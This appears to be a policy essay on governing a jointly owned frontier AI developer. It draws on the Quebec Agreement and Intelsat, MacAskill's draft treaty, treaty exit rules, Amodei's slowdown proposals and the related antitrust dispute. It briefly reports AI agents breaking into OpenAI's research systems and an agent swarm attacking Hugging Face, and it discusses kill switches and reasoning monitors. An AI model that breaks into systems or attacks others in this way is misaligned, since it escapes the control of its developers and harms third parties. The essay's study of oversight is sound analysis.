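In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb, and each promised not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain agreed to its use against Japan in July 1945, when both governments wanted the war over. American senators who learned of Britain's veto in 1947 were appalled. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto, which had never blocked a use of the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of information.

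A member that leaves a joint project can take what it learned with it. Congress cut Britain off from most American atomic secrets in 1946, but British scientists had already worked at Los Alamos during the war, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. A state that left a joint AI developer might need far less than six years to build its own system, particularly if it had a copy of the model weights.

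A single employee may be able to take a jointly owned developer's technology elsewhere. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the uranium-enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. More owners usually means more people with access, and dividing up the weights doesn't stop those people from passing on what they remember.

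A member's ability to leave also affects the weight of its vote. Only a member with the chips to carry on alone can threaten to leave unless the others raise the limit. In any project that includes the United States, the American vote would probably count for more than its formal share.

### An "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill has written one of the most concrete designs for a joint developer, including a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more companies to do the work.

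Members would need the project's permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Countries that stayed out but kept to the same limit would receive a share of the profits and cheap access to some models. Countries that neither joined nor kept to the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing. Later members could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies that bought shares would get no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that most of the benefit comes from giving other countries influence over a few decisions, and that the United States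 is more likely to accept a project it runs day to day.

The nine founders together would hold 67 percent, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions. But if companies bought the whole 23 percent, and only voting shares counted towards the total, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent, and could take even major decisions alone. In the main text of his note, MacAskill prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). His draft treaty omits that requirement.

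The list of major decisions matters as much as the voting rule. It includes deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty, but not starting a training run. The United States could therefore approve a training run alone unless the project's scaling policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, forbade it. Because enforcement is also a major decision, the other members, with at most 48 percent of the votes, could not punish the United States if it broke the rules.

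A supermajority rule protects whatever happens when the members can't agree, so it protects a capability limit only if deadlock leaves the developer at or below that limit. The treaty could require two-thirds of the members to approve each large training run and let any third halt one. MacAskill proposes hardware controls that go partway towards this. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States, and decrypting the model weights would take six founders. These controls would probably need chips with shared locks of a kind nobody has yet built.

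MacAskill wants the project to build superintelligence eventually. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it was well ahead of everyone else. He accepts that this would speed up AI, and would "gladly trade" an earlier arrival for more control over when to stop and start. He thinks the ability to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. His design therefore describes in detail who could stop the developer, but it does not commit the owners to stopping it. He is tentative about the idea and expects many of the details to be wrong.

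### What happened to Intelsat

Intelsat began in 1964 under an interim agreement that gave the United States about 61 percent of the votes, though important decisions also needed support from other members. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes. So a leading state can give up control of a joint project, at least when it still needs its partners and they have a fixed date to renegotiate. MacAskill copies the fixed date, with a permanent treaty due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. But the power shift problem applies here too, because a United States that already had AGI might need its partners much less.

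Intelsat's monopoly did not last as long as the organisation. Its members had agreed to consult one another before backing rival systems, so as not to do it serious economic harm. In 1984 President Reagan declared that separate American satellite systems were in the national interest, and a private competitor, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite four years later. The United States, Intelsat's largest owner, had come to prefer competition, and the other members could not hold it to the old arrangement. If a ban on outside frontier training ended the same way, the joint developer would be racing competitors again.

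### If the project still builds superintelligence

Other designs emphasize the ban more. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Companies could still build narrow systems, but member states would prohibit frontier work outside the consortium.

MIRI (2025) considers almost exactly this case, a single project under tight international controls with everything else banned, and predicts that "by far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die". The prediction follows from MIRI's wider view that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue aims people would find acceptable. A joint project would remove the pressure of a race, but its researchers would still lack that knowledge, and its member governments could all vote for the same mistake.

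One reply is that a monopoly would have time to acquire the knowledge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that a year or two would be enough and expects that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, a pause of a few months at the critical moment would do little to answer MIRI's objection.

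A reader could also accept MIRI's pessimism and still prefer one project to a race between several companies. That defence works only if the complete ban MIRI would prefer cannot be achieved.

The more promising reply to MIRI's objection is that a joint developer does not have to build superintelligence. One note in Forethought's series proposes that an international project restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all automating AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting. The note leaves open whether the dangerous abilities can be separated technically from the helpful ones. MIRI's objection applies fully only to a project that builds superintelligence, so it is a reason to bind a joint developer as tightly as a private one.

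### Reassuring the countries outside

China might still fear a project jointly owned by American allies enough to attack. Patell and Guest divide the ways the United States could reassure such a rival into costly signals and what they call *foreclosure guarantees*. These guarantees are steps that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to threaten the rival's survival, even if it wanted to.

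Public promises are a weak signal here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they may have no leverage left by then.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which adversaries are unsure what is coming. An adversary may doubt that AI can confer a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it. If the adversary puts the first two chances at 50 percent each and the third at 40 percent, the overall danger is 10 percent. If it would go to war at 8 percent, a promise that halves the third chance lowers the danger to 5 percent and may keep the peace. If the adversary were certain of the first two, the same promise would lower the danger only from 40 to 20 percent, which is still above 8 percent.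 Those doubts may fade as AI improves, which would make reassurance harder just as it became more urgent.

Joint ownership could act as a partial foreclosure guarantee. If the United States needed five partners to decrypt its strongest model, it could not easily use the model alone. Joint ownership could also help with the type shift problem, since nine governments are less likely to all turn aggressive together than one is to do so alone. Neither effect might reassure China much, because the partners would be American allies. MacAskill would encourage China to join, and leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make that easier, but he presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder.

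### How a limit should end

Owners will be more willing to accept a limit if they know how it can end. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets out conditions under which it would end because its purpose had been achieved. Their exit provisions mostly cover states that want to leave early.

Finke imagines NATO's members and China agreeing to cap training compute, and asks what should trigger a higher cap. A trigger should above all track the real risk, then respect each state's sovereignty, be easy to verify and, last, have precedent. A fixed expiry date is simple to verify, but developers could spend the final year preparing to scale up rapidly once the cap expires. A panel of experts might judge the risk better, though governments may not accept its verdict. Finke recommends a fixed period,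 during which a new organisation would write the conditions for raising the cap, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

A withdrawing state would give four months' notice. Finke chose this length because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could withdraw in time to stay ahead. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 treaties in an earlier study have longer notice periods.

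A four-month notice period is very short for a promise that is supposed to be hard to repeal, and a joint developer might be able to set a longer one. Finke's figure is based on the assumption that members can't stop an outsider from acquiring computing power. Owners who controlled the chip supply could set a notice period of two years.

A long notice period also gives the departing state time to prepare. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, another of Finke's cases, required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and was free of the treaty at the end of 1936. It designed the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, during those two years and began construction in 1937. A state leaving an AI agreement should therefore have to keep its chips under inspection until the notice period ends, and then give up its share of the project's chips and weights. Even this would work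 only if someone were able to collect them. North Korea has tested nuclear weapons even though the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

### Amodei's three steps

The nearest thing to a live test of joint restraint is the attempt by competing AI companies to slow down together. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, 2026. He gave two reasons for it: AI was speeding up its own development, and the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if it had been more capable. He proposed three steps:

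1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Of the three steps, Amodei committed only to the first, and only for Anthropic. Anthropic promised to let outsiders watch it but made no promise about its speed. The other two need other people to act.

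Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman backed the call for a slowdown the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also responded favourably. ABC News noted that the proposals depended on cooperation among the companies and, to some extent, on regulation, and that President Trump had pushed back. The White House has since moved partway towards the proposals. According to Amodei, it has published an accord that favours steps similar to embedded evaluators and has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

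OpenAI had already slowed one model on its own. 凤凰网科技's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the company suspended reinforcement learning on its newest model for about two weeks after its agents broke into its research systems in July. In one week of August, it cut the chips assigned to its Astra-class models by 59.2 percent and gave its other models 17.2 percent more, which offset about 85 percent of the cut. Those figures imply that total chip use fell by only about 2 percent, so a company can hold back its most worrying model and still do almost as much research.

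### When restraint looks like a cartel

American competition law makes the second step risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to improve products more slowly looks a lot like one. Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

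On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. It describes a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The public statements that make a joint promise believable are therefore also the evidence against the companies. A credible commitment needs a penalty for breaking the promise, but damages would punish the companies for keeping it.

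Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, though many wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 case in which engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition. The Chamber is a business lobby, but the preference for guidance seems reasonable. An agency can tell companies in advance which agreements it will leave alone, and can withdraw the guidance if they abuse it, but it cannot stop private lawsuits.

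*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for laboratories that share information about threats. An agreement on the pace of research would be a much larger step than sharing that information.

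A company without rivals can slow its own research without conspiring with anyone, although regulators might block the merger that created it. Joint ownership carries more antitrust risk. In 2010 the US Supreme Court held that American football teams could still be conspiring when they licensed their logos through a company they owned together, because the teams remained separate businesses. AI companies that set up a joint developer but kept competing elsewhere could face the same argument. A statute limiting capabilities would avoid most of this risk, and companies are generally free to lobby for one together.

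### The Chinese lead time

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 percent of that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Amodei thinks the United States has time for reasonable precautions and wants tighter export controls on chips to protect its advantage. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees.

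Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead. If safety takes many years and the lead is less than a year, no group of democracies can wait long enough without China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* also argues that a democratic coalition is too narrow and proposes a body linked to the United Nations with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

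Who should own a joint developer therefore depends heavily on whether the necessary delay is months or years. Allied democracies could probably manage a pause of a few months without China. To maintain a limit for ten years, they would need China as a member or a reliable way to keep it short of chips, and Chinese leaders may be less willing to join a project whose founders are trying to restrict China's chip supply.

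### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House, makes the more specific accusation that Anthropic circulated model legislation in Congress that defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations (remarks reproduced in InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎*, 2026). Today's largest models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, and California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Because the count of operations includes later training, a start-up that adapted a large open model might have to pay for audits and evaluators that only a big company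 could easily afford.

A low threshold can be defended on safety grounds because better algorithms keep reducing the compute a dangerous model needs, but this does not address Sacks's point about start-ups that merely adapt an existing model. Amodei's other positions are less consistent with the charge. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and says that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for both that law and that legal protection.

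Capture could also help create a sole developer by driving out everyone else. The remaining developers might then own the market, and perhaps a joint project, under a limit they wrote themselves. To guard against this, a legislature could scale compliance costs to each developer's size and give developers no vote on the limit, as in MacAskill's proposal to sell companies non-voting shares.

### Speed or level?

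At the end of November, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a requirement that safeguards keep up with capabilities. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. According to InfoQ, Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others.

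In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days close to worthless. Over six generations of models, they would add up to 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months for the proposed legal wait. In both cases the developer could keep using its previous model for research, so the actual delay might be shorter.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the fear that a listed company can't afford even a brief pause.

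On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman called for a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to InfoQ, the limit would rise as safety improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity* as a common measure a week earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a stronger model has a lower score. Pachocki reported that its logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. Companies could agree not to go below some value until they had, for instance, better ways to monitor a model's reasoning.

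Perplexity has the advantage that two teams can run the same model on the same text and compare results. But it mainly reflects a model's first stage of training, so a developer could stop at the agreed value and keep improving the model in other ways. Anthropic's waiting period would cover some of that work, because it applies to what a new model is used for.

Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that by December 8 the two companies were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but still disagreed about how to measure this and when to slow down. The owners of a joint developer could have the same disagreement. If the treaty named no measure, an owner that wanted to push capabilities could favour whichever measure showed the developer well below the limit. The owners could avoid this by adopting several measures at the start and agreeing that the developer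 must stop when it reaches the limit on any of them.
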